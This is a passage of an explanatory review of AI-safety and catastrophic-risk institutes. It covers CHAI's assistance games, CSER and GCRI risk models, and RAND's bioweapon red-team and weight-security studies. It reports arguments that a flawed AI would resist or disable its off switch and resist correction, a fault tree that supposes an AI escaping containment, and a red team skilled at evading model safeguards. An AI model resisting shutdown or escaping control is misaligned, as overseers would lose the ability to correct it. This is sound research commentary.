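The sharpest criticism came from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a MIRI-funded paper on what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have got a sign wrong, in which case the robot expects to gain 54 exactly when the human will lose 50. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can ever gain from the robot's actions.

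An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, the human's expected payoff is 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey concluded that a shutdown button should depend on one small, well-tested part of the system, since it is meant to work when everything else has failed.

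MIRI calls its more general objection the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. MIRI argues that a very capable machine would do this. Once it had learned all it could about people, it would no longer have a reason to defer to them. If its method of learning was flawed, it would pursue the wrong goal and resist correction.

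Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell replied that a machine with more to learn would act cautiously and ask permission, and that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out better ones from the start. He thought that even if the designers had ruled out the exactly right goal, one that captured 99.9 per cent of what people value would probably serve people far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can predict that moment and resist shutdown in advance. He expected any learning rule people can now write down to end up far from human values.

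The two disagree mainly about how wrong the machine's final beliefs would be. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of the off switch. The table shows that the machine becomes less willing to defer as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified, so uncertainty about the goal cannot protect people from a mistake in how the machine learns it. But this doesn't show that such a machine would learn disastrous values. People give plenty of evidence that they do not want to die, and only a badly flawed learning method would miss it. A harder problem is that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and someone has to decide how the machine should interpret them.

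### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve except in tiny examples, because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have and everything the robot might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but their experiments still used only a handful of possible goals.

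In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a version of Minecraft in which a human copies a house from a plan and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, instead separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

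Training the assistant also required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning so that it built at a human pace. They tested assistants with this simulated human on houses not used in training. One assistant tested for comparison had learned to predict a builder's actions, much as coding tools complete a programmer's text. Another had further training on the actions of an expert human assistant.

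| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

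This is good evidence that the method can produce a useful assistant, but the experiment did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because judging single moves in Minecraft is difficult. The assistant had also practised on similar houses with an exact score, which nobody can supply for human values.

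Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes. Under the usual method of inference, if the robot initially gives the right shape a 30 per cent chance, the human's most informative move raises this to only 46 per cent, so the robot builds the wrong shape. Under Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, the robot assumes that the human may be choosing moves to communicate, and it can identify the right shape from a single move. The method gives exact solutions only for a restricted class of games. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), earlier methods such as AssistanceZero worked well in experiments but had no proof that they would learn to play optimally.

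### Influence on companies and governments

AI companies have adopted little of this directly. They usually train assistants with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shares Russell's premise that a machine should learn what people want instead of having programmers write it down. Russell had worked on inferring goals from behaviour since the late 1990s. But in this training, raters usually judge single answers, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for deceiving the rater and gives it little incentive to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's real goal, so a model can't increase its reward by deceiving the user.

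They propose, as future work, training chatbots this way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This approach would face the inner alignment problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, since training can reward a model for deferring without ensuring that it is uncertain about the user's goal. So far, assistance games have been useful mainly to other researchers, who have extended and criticised them at several universities.

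Russell's influence on governments has come more from his standing than from these theorems. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021 and has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should be required to have an off switch, for use if they break into other computers, for example. Congress did not make this law. He had that standing before CHAI existed, so the centre deserves only part of the credit for his influence.

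CHAI's effect on the field through its students is easier to see. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on both 2016 papers, finished his doctorate in 2021 and joined the faculty at MIT, according to AXRP. Jaime Fernández Fisac worked on assistance games at Berkeley and now does so at Princeton. Rohin Shah, another of Russell's students, went to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, and Dragan later took charge of safety and alignment research there. Adam Gleave co-founded the research non-profit FAR AI. CHAI trains far fewer people than GovAI, because a doctorate takes about five years and GovAI's fellowship takes three months, but some of CHAI's graduates now train their own students.

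## Cambridge's existential risk centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (many risks)

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American non-profit, argue most directly for studying catastrophic risks together. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started CSER in 2012. FHI's researchers mostly studied hazards one at a time. Baum and several people at CSER think this gives the wrong answer, because what happens with one hazard changes the danger from the others.

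### The case for studying risks together

Jehn and colleagues describe early research in this field as separate assessments of nuclear war, AI and other hazards, and give Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples. The critics they cite include Baum, Luke Kemp and Rumtin Sepasspour. All three have held posts or affiliations at CSER, and Kemp is a co-author of the review, so the criticism comes from a small group of connected researchers.

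They first argue that risks interact, which is why Sepasspour objects to "siloed" thinking about single hazards. According to CSER's *Global systemic risk*, the causes of risk can affect one another, a small local shock can spread, and slow stresses can leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. A 2013 paper listed in Baum's (2026) overview of past research gives an example. Countries could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but the particles soon fall out, so the spraying would have to continue. If a nuclear war or a pandemic stopped it, the warming that the particles had prevented would follow quickly, and the survivors would face a second disaster. Someone who studied only the war or only the climate would underestimate the harm.

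A remedy for one risk can make another worse. Nuclear explosives that countries keep ready to deflect an asteroid, for instance, could make a war more likely or more destructive. Baum and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2019. To use invented figures, if a deflection programme removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a collision that kills everyone, but raises the yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity by more than one in 100,000, it causes more deaths on average than it prevents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision but have no special knowledge of the chance of war.

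The last premise is that vulnerability matters as well as hazard. Kemp and others want to split risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response, as researchers on floods and earthquakes already do. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), by Constantin Arnscheidt of CSER and co-authors, develops this idea. They use "amplification" for the process by which society turns a shock into something much larger, and "latent risk" for a danger that becomes active only in certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe. One of their illustrations is a row of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, global trade makes up for a bad harvest in one country but can spread a failure to many.

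This premise leads to a disagreement with FHI, whose researchers used the fossil record to argue that natural hazards are much less dangerous than those people create. Baum argued in 2023 that the risk of a natural catastrophe may be larger than earlier studies estimated. Early humans survived eruptions and impacts without power grids or world trade, but people today depend on both. The two positions are partly compatible, because the fossil evidence is about extinction and Baum's argument is about the collapse of civilisation.

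If all three premises are right, adding up separate estimates for each hazard gives the wrong total. Some of the best protection may also work against several hazards. A food reserve, for example, would help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease.

### Why specialists disagree

Specialists reply that each hazard needs its own experts. Nobody can be expert in virology, nuclear command systems and machine learning at once, and the number of possible interactions between hazards grows quickly. Ten hazards form 45 pairs, far more than a small institute could study well. Teodoridis and colleagues' study of mathematicians suggests that specialist knowledge matters most in fast-moving subjects, where only people who know the field closely can see what a new result makes possible.

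The critics have also done more to show that interactions are possible than to show how large they are. Arnscheidt and co-authors say that their framework is not a complete causal model, and the framework doesn't estimate how much of the total risk comes from interactions. If most of the risk comes from one or two hazards acting alone, specialists lose little by ignoring the other hazards. Even if interactions are important, it doesn't follow that one institute should study them all, because specialists at different institutes can work together.

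This reply depends on someone arranging the collaboration. But a donor who funds work on AI and one who funds work on pandemics may each expect the other to fund work on how the two risks connect, and a specialist gains little by studying how their own remedy affects someone else's problem.

AI-assisted bioterrorism is a good test of the argument because it combines two hazards that different people study. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting about it in Washington. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants compared how the AI and biosecurity communities define and assess risk. People who test AI models can measure how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, but they cannot say how many people would want to start an epidemic or how far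 it would spread.

Righetti's model at GovAI shows that the premises about interaction and vulnerability hold in this case. One of its inputs is the number of deaths in an epidemic, which depends on vaccines, protective equipment and hospitals. If better preparation halved that number, expected deaths after Righetti's hypothetical AI advance would fall from 14,000 a year to 7,000, a reduction of more than half of the 12,000 extra deaths attributed to AI. Better preparation would also save lives in natural epidemics, and it would still work if a developer's safeguards failed. Someone who looks only at AI models could easily overlook preparation.

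Remedies also conflict here. Limits on access to computing power can slow the spread of the largest general-purpose models, but they may miss small specialised ones and can concentrate power among those who control the chips. Under the definition of existential risk that includes a permanent dictatorship, the limits would then reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

The example supports all three premises but not the conclusion that one institute must study every hazard, because GovAI built its model with outside help. Specialists may still need someone to study the connections between hazards, but not necessarily at the same institute.

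### Three reports on AI from Cambridge

CSER helped to write three long reports on AI governance between 2018 and 2024. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examines how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI against others within about five years. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Of its 26 authors, four worked at CSER, seven at FHI and three at OpenAI.

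*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. For example, fraudsters used to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and writing a convincing one to a few. A system that writes convincing messages automatically lets them send those to a million people too. The report also covers physical attacks, such as drone attacks, and political ones, such as mass surveillance and tailored propaganda. It recommends that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider misuse when they choose and publish their work, that the field borrow good practice from subjects such as computer security, and that a wider range of people join the discussion.

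Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between competitors who neglect safety. They called the dangers from such races real and urgent but beyond the report's scope. Limiting the scope was a reasonable way to keep the subject manageable, but it excluded the kind of interaction that CSER's systemic risk researchers consider most neglected.

*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for Britain's national assessment of research, makes the strongest claim about the report's effect. The report had suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some results, which the case study attributes to "the CSER recommendation". CSER staff then helped the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, write guidance on publication. The case study also records citations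 in a House of Lords report and in a report from a programme led by two American security agencies.

A delayed release is a decision, so this is better evidence than a citation. However, universities write these case studies to claim credit, because the assessment affects their funding. Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company may have been acting on its own employees' views. The lead author was at FHI, and people at several organisations developed the idea, so CSER deserves only part of the credit.

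*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) notes that AI companies had published ethical principles that outsiders could not check. It proposes that companies make verifiable claims, which it defines as statements that evidence could show to be false. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to test, but outsiders could check a statement about how much computing power a company used to train a model. Verifiable claims could also reduce the racing problem that FHI had modelled, because a company that can confirm its rivals are taking precautions has less reason to skip its own.

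The report makes ten recommendations:

| Part of the system | What the report recommends |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Research on outside audits; teams that attack a developer's own systems to find flaws; rewards for people who report bias or safety problems; sharing information about incidents |
| Software | Records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did; research on how models reach their answers; tools that protect privacy in machine learning |
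| Hardware | Security features in AI chips; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; public money for academics' computing |

Three of the 59 authors had posts at CSER, and two of them were among the five who led the work. All three also had posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies only AI. An appendix discusses verification in arms control, so the authors also drew on work about another hazard.

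Several of these ideas have since become normal practice or law. Outside evaluation and incident reporting, for example, are both in the EU's Code of Practice. Markus Anderljung, one of the 2020 report's 59 authors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the report's ideas could have reached the drafters through him. But many others were proposing audits by then, and nothing shows that the Code would have been different without the report.

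*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models, which, unlike chips, can be copied at almost no cost. It gives four reasons: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to someone, officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

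Governments could use compute to see who is building powerful systems, to influence which systems people build, and to enforce rules. For instance, they could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of AI chips, or give academics cheap access to compute. They could also limit how many chips a user can link together, or design hardware so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. The authors disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable.

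Sastry and colleagues also discuss how the policies could go wrong. Monitoring could expose personal data or trade secrets. More efficient algorithms could let developers build dangerous systems with less compute, and countries under restrictions could smuggle chips or make their own. The report therefore suggests leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

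Governments had adopted the general approach before the report came out in February 2024. They were restricting chip exports and subsidising chip production. In October 2023 the US president ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though the next president revoked the order. In December EU negotiators agreed that regulators would presume a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The report cannot have caused these decisions, though it may have helped officials think about what to do next.

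Only one of the paper's 19 authors, Shahar Avin, gave CSER as an affiliation. Haydn Belfield, one of the three corresponding authors, also worked at CSER but listed the Leverhulme Centre instead. Five authors worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI. An appendix compares compute with uranium, which governments have long tracked to control nuclear weapons. The comparison applies knowledge of one catastrophic risk to another, though most of the paper's authors were AI specialists.

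### *Climate Endgame* and the AI reports

CSER's argument about interacting risks influenced its work on climate change more than it influenced these three reports. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and ten co-authors argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of global warming. They were less concerned with heat alone than with the harms it could cause, including famine, war and disease. They proposed research on how such harms might combine, and asked the UN's climate panel for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

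The reports on AI mostly analyse one technology and recommend ways to control it. They borrow from computer security and arms control, which supports the claim that methods developed for one hazard can be applied to another. But an AI-only institute could have published any of them, and many of their authors came from AI-only institutes. *Climate Endgame* would have been much harder to write at an institute that studied only the climate, because it depends on research about war, food and the collapse of past societies.

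Much of CSER's influence on officials has also come from its general work. Natalie Jones and others recommended in a paper that a group of British parliamentarians be created to speak for future generations, and CSER researchers then helped to create one. Its coordinator told the university that the group would not exist without CSER's research. This meets the test of a decision-maker naming the work as a reason, although such a parliamentary group cannot make law. The UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council also commissioned a review of catastrophic risk from CSER to help them write a briefing note on extreme hazards. Sundaram and Mani (2025) published the review as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

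CSER had some success on AI in its early years. In 2016 Price, then its academic director, suggested to a parliamentary inquiry that the government set up a standing body to monitor AI. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, and the government later created an advisory centre with a similar role. Price also led the Leverhulme Centre, so the credit is again hard to divide between it and CSER.

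### CSER's staff, money and teaching

In January 2025 CSER listed 18 people as full-time staff: ten researchers, two directors, a project manager and five administrators, some of whom also worked for CSER's parent institute. The researchers covered subjects from volcanoes to epidemics, so only a few could have worked mainly on AI. Several people known for work on AI, including Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas and John Burden, were listed as former staff.

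Some of the AI work had moved to AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER runs with the Leverhulme Centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of it when CSER reorganised for 2019 to 2024. CSER now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, where the other two centres study only AI. Cambridge has therefore put its AI specialists in their own centres and kept a general institute beside them, which is close to the arrangement recommended in the specialists' reply.

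CSER's donors are more varied than those of GovAI or MIRI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records a grant of $1,606,435 for the three years to November 2022, on the grounds that someone needed to study global risks "as a whole". The foundation had already supported CSER from 2015 to 2018. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from Cambridge's Isaac Newton Trust and thanked nine other donors by name, including the Grantham Foundation, which funds environmental work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

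Studying many risks therefore gave CSER access to donors who might never have supported an AI safety institute. But the sums are small by comparison. The later Templeton grant came to about $535,000 a year, less than 5 per cent of what GovAI spent in 2025. CSER did sometimes receive money for AI work. In spring 2024 it announced that one of its researchers, Alexandru Marcoci, had won funding from Open Philanthropy to test AI agents on realistic tasks. By January 2025 he too was listed among former staff.

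CSER also teaches a one-year master's course in Global Risk and Resilience, which took its first students in October 2025. According to the University of Cambridge, students take two core modules on the causes of risk and ways to reduce it, at least four specialist modules, and a course on methods for thinking about the future. A dissertation counts for half the mark. CSER also supervises doctoral students. Degrees give a university a reason to keep a research centre, and FHI did not offer any at Oxford.

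The political scientist S.M. Amadae became director in March 2025. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. She had earlier written with Avin on machine learning and nuclear weapons. Amadae points out in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (May 2026) that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. She worries that they might default to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. An AI expert might measure that tendency, but judging when it could start a war also requires knowledge of nuclear command, so a multi-hazard institute should be well placed to study the question.

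The article announces CSER's new textbook and open course on nuclear weapons, so CSER's most visible recent work is about nuclear war.

### GCRI's models of AI catastrophe

GCRI has always been much smaller than CSER, and its most distinctive work applies the methods of risk analysis to subjects with little or no data. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and a colleague used fault trees to study how a false alarm might start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In 2017 Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH, a similar model of artificial superintelligence that arises when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. They had applied a method from one hazard to another, as the breadth hypothesis predicts.

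Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear reactor or an aircraft could fail. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the events that could cause it. They join events with an "and" if all of them must happen, and with an "or" if any one is enough. When the events are independent, the probability of an "and" is the product of their probabilities, and the probability of an "or" is 1 minus the probability that none of them happens.

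A tree much simpler than ASI-PATH, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a self-improving AI (50 per cent), that it has dangerous goals, and that attempts to contain it fail (50 per cent). It might have dangerous goals either because its designers chose them badly (20 per cent) or because training went wrong (25 per cent). The chance of dangerous goals is then

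1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.40,

and the chance of catastrophe is

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10.

The tree also shows where effort would help most. Halving the chance that training goes wrong lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 7.5, while halving the chance that containment fails lowers it to 5. These figures assume that the failures are independent, but they may not be. An AI with dangerous goals has a reason to escape, so containment might fail 90 per cent of the time in those cases, which would raise the risk to 18 per cent.

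ASI-PATH is useful mainly for making people state which steps they think a catastrophe requires. It could not produce a reliable probability because nobody had data on those steps. GCRI's later model of nuclear war could draw on 60 historical incidents, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but in 2017 there was no comparable record for advanced AI. ASI-PATH also follows the theories of its time, in which the main danger was a single system that rapidly improved itself.

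Researchers who concentrate on AI now use similar methods. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces how six kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, could lead from a hazard to harm. The paper shows that AI specialists can use such methods without working at a multi-hazard institute. Causal diagrams are common in risk analysis, so the similarity isn't proof that GCRI influenced Chin.

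GCRI also tried to find out who was building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Its 2017 survey used public sources to look for every active project and recorded details such as each project's country, size, goals, military links and work on safety. It found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the projects did no visible work on safety. A follow-up in 2020 found 72 projects in 37 countries.

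The surveys gave evidence on how many teams were in the race, which FHI's racing model had left open. They cannot settle the question, because they would miss a secret project and they count small academic groups along with large companies. In a race to build the first powerful system, only the few teams near the front matter much. The surveys were more useful to policymakers, who could see which countries and institutions any agreement would have to include.

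Baum assessed existing systems more directly in a 2024 paper on whether large language models could take over the world. Theorists had already suggested which abilities an AI would need to do this. Baum arranged these into a seven-part framework and found that language models fell short on all seven parts. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) concludes that people should monitor future models against the same criteria.

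This kind of checklist is easier to use than a fault tree, because researchers can test a model's abilities even when they cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the verdict applied to the models of 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The framework is now more useful as a list of things to measure than as reassurance. GCRI had no laboratory, so it depended on AI specialists to make the measurements. In 2026, Baum still thought an imminent takeover was unlikely, but described the uncertainty as worrying.

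Some of GCRI's other AI work drew on environmental ethics. Developers who want an AI to follow society's values have to decide whose values count, and Baum criticised the field for giving little thought to animals and other nonhumans. A later paper warned that people could manipulate such a system, as they can manipulate an election, by changing the values it adds together. This is a problem for any alignment method that relies on human preferences, including CHAI's. Other researchers have raised related objections.

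### From five people to one

GCRI had five core staff at its peak in 2021 and 2022. In late 2024 Barrett left for the US Department of Homeland Security, making Baum the only member of the core team. Baum considered closing the institute. GCRI still produced five publications that year, including a survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19. It also advised 23 people on their careers or projects and had three fellows.

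In the annual report, Baum blames a "siloed environment" in which people were more interested in work on specific risks than in GCRI's agenda. Baum also takes "full responsibility" for the institute's size and admits putting off things that should have been done long before. The report does not list the mistakes, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

The explanation about silos is plausible, because GCRI shrank while donors were spending more on AI and GovAI was growing. A donor who cares about AI can see what a team of AI specialists will do with a grant, whereas the benefits of a general institute are harder to predict. This explains why GCRI struggled to raise money, but it doesn't show whether its research was worth funding. CSER made much the same argument and kept a staff of 18, with the help of a famous university and a wider group of donors. GCRI had no university behind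 it and no single popular subject to attract funds.

Having only one core member is a particular problem for an institute that wants to compare every risk, because no one can know enough about all of them. Baum has dealt with this by working with others. For example, an August 2026 report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk had four co-authors with backgrounds in military affairs and international security.

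### A turn to citizens

Since 2025 Baum has written mostly about democracy. In a July 2026 letter, Baum argues that American democracy has been weakening since about the 1970s, and that this makes climate change, nuclear war and AI harder to deal with. Baum, a risk expert, also criticises the profession for usually giving politically neutral advice straight to officials, which leaves out ordinary citizens and builds no public pressure when officials ignore it. Baum now wants experts to help citizens organise.

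The new strategy follows from the argument for studying risks together, because a government that responds to its citizens might handle many dangers better. It also resembles Carla Cremer's complaint that FHI should have studied the institutions behind the risks. Baum's main examples are the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control, the climate movement and recent protests against data centres. These show that campaigns can change policy, but not that they usually reduce catastrophic risk. Baum admits that campaigns can also do harm, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

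MIRI has also turned from research to persuading the public, but its leaders want one specific result. Baum's aim is broader, and progress towards it will be harder to measure. By July 2026, work towards it had produced seven articles on democracy and catastrophic risk, but organising citizens across the United States would take far more people than GCRI has.

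## RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (many risks)

Baum's complaint that risk experts take their advice straight to officials fits RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) well. RAND does much of its research under contract to American government departments. CLTR, a London think tank, writes proposals that British ministers and civil servants could adopt. Government decisions should therefore be easier to trace to their work than to a philosopher's book or a theorem.

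### Planning a biological attack with a chatbot

In 2023 politicians and AI company leaders worried publicly that language models might help terrorists make biological weapons, but there was very little evidence either way. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack for one of four invented groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each group, one team had only the internet, one also had language model A, and one also had language model B. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone familiar with language models.

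Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used the Delphi method, in which experts score alone, hear the highest and lowest scorers explain themselves, and then score again. RAND researchers had developed this method in the 1950s, and one of its early uses was to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. A plan's final score, its viability, was the geometric mean of its two marks:

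viability = √(biology × operations).

Under this formula, a good operational plan could not make up for hopeless biology. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.4 rather than the 2.9 that an ordinary average would have given.

| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
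| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the study found no sign that either model helped. None of the plans scored as satisfactory.

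Twelve teams are too few to rule out a useful amount of help from a model. The published figures imply a 95 per cent range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The people in a team also seem to have mattered more than the tools. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with access to a model to one of the scenarios. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all, but mainly because it read published research carefully. It also skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

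Model A refused many questions, so the experiment partly measured its safeguards rather than its capabilities. OpenAI reported a similar test the same month, with 100 participants and a research version of its model that had fewer safeguards. The gains from using it were small and not statistically significant, which suggests that refusals were not the only reason for RAND's result.

Mouton and colleagues also gave a historical reason for doubt. A database of terrorism records only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks over 50 years, and their median death toll was zero. (The report gives this share as 0.0001 per cent, but it is nearly 0.02 per cent.)

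### What newer models changed

The null result applied to the models of summer 2023, and Mouton and colleagues advised monitoring later ones. In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting everything the models could offer.

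Laboratory work is harder to teach through text. Hong and colleagues, including Righetti, who worked on the bioterrorism model, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Novices with AI did about 1.4 times as well across a set of laboratory tasks as those without it, but the result was also consistent with no effect, and no group completed all the core tasks. There is now stronger evidence that AI helps specialists with planning. In a 2026 Anthropic test of 33 biologists with doctorates, those with AI access scored 0.64 out of 1 and those without scored 0.37, though even the best plans made with AI were not fully workable.

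RAND researchers have become more worried too. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can learn only by practice. In dialogues with the researchers, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The paper also cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The dialogues are evidence of what models can explain, but they had no comparison group and didn't test how many people could follow the explanations. The laboratory trial suggests that practice still matters for novices.

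Later research covers agents, which can operate other software, as well as chatbots. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biology programs and found that they could choose the programs and begin to use them. This could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, although the study did not test whether agents could design anything dangerous. RAND has also applied the method to cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied how much models help people attack computers, and recommended that governments require developers to report such help.

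RAND's knowledge of older hazards helped the red-team study a good deal. The study needed people who could invent realistic attackers and judge a plan as a whole, and a team of AI specialists might have only counted alarming answers. GovAI later used the study's scoring scale in its bioterrorism model, so the study meets the test of others building on the work.

### Five levels of protection against theft

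A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, however carefully the developer tested it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop.

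| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
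| 5 | Such a state's top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The report recommends specific defences for each level. Early steps include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

The levels gave companies and officials a common way to describe how much protection a model needs. Google DeepMind used them in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommends level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published by another group in 2026, uses RAND's terminology and sets out a first set of detailed requirements for data centres at the highest level.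 Google DeepMind's use of the levels is good evidence of RAND's influence, but it doesn't show that any company has reached a given level, and outsiders have little means of checking.

Expertise in other hazards contributed less to this report than to the red-team study. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. But the report is about computer security, and Dan Lahav, another author, ran an AI security company. RAND's long experience with state secrets probably helped more than its knowledge of disease.

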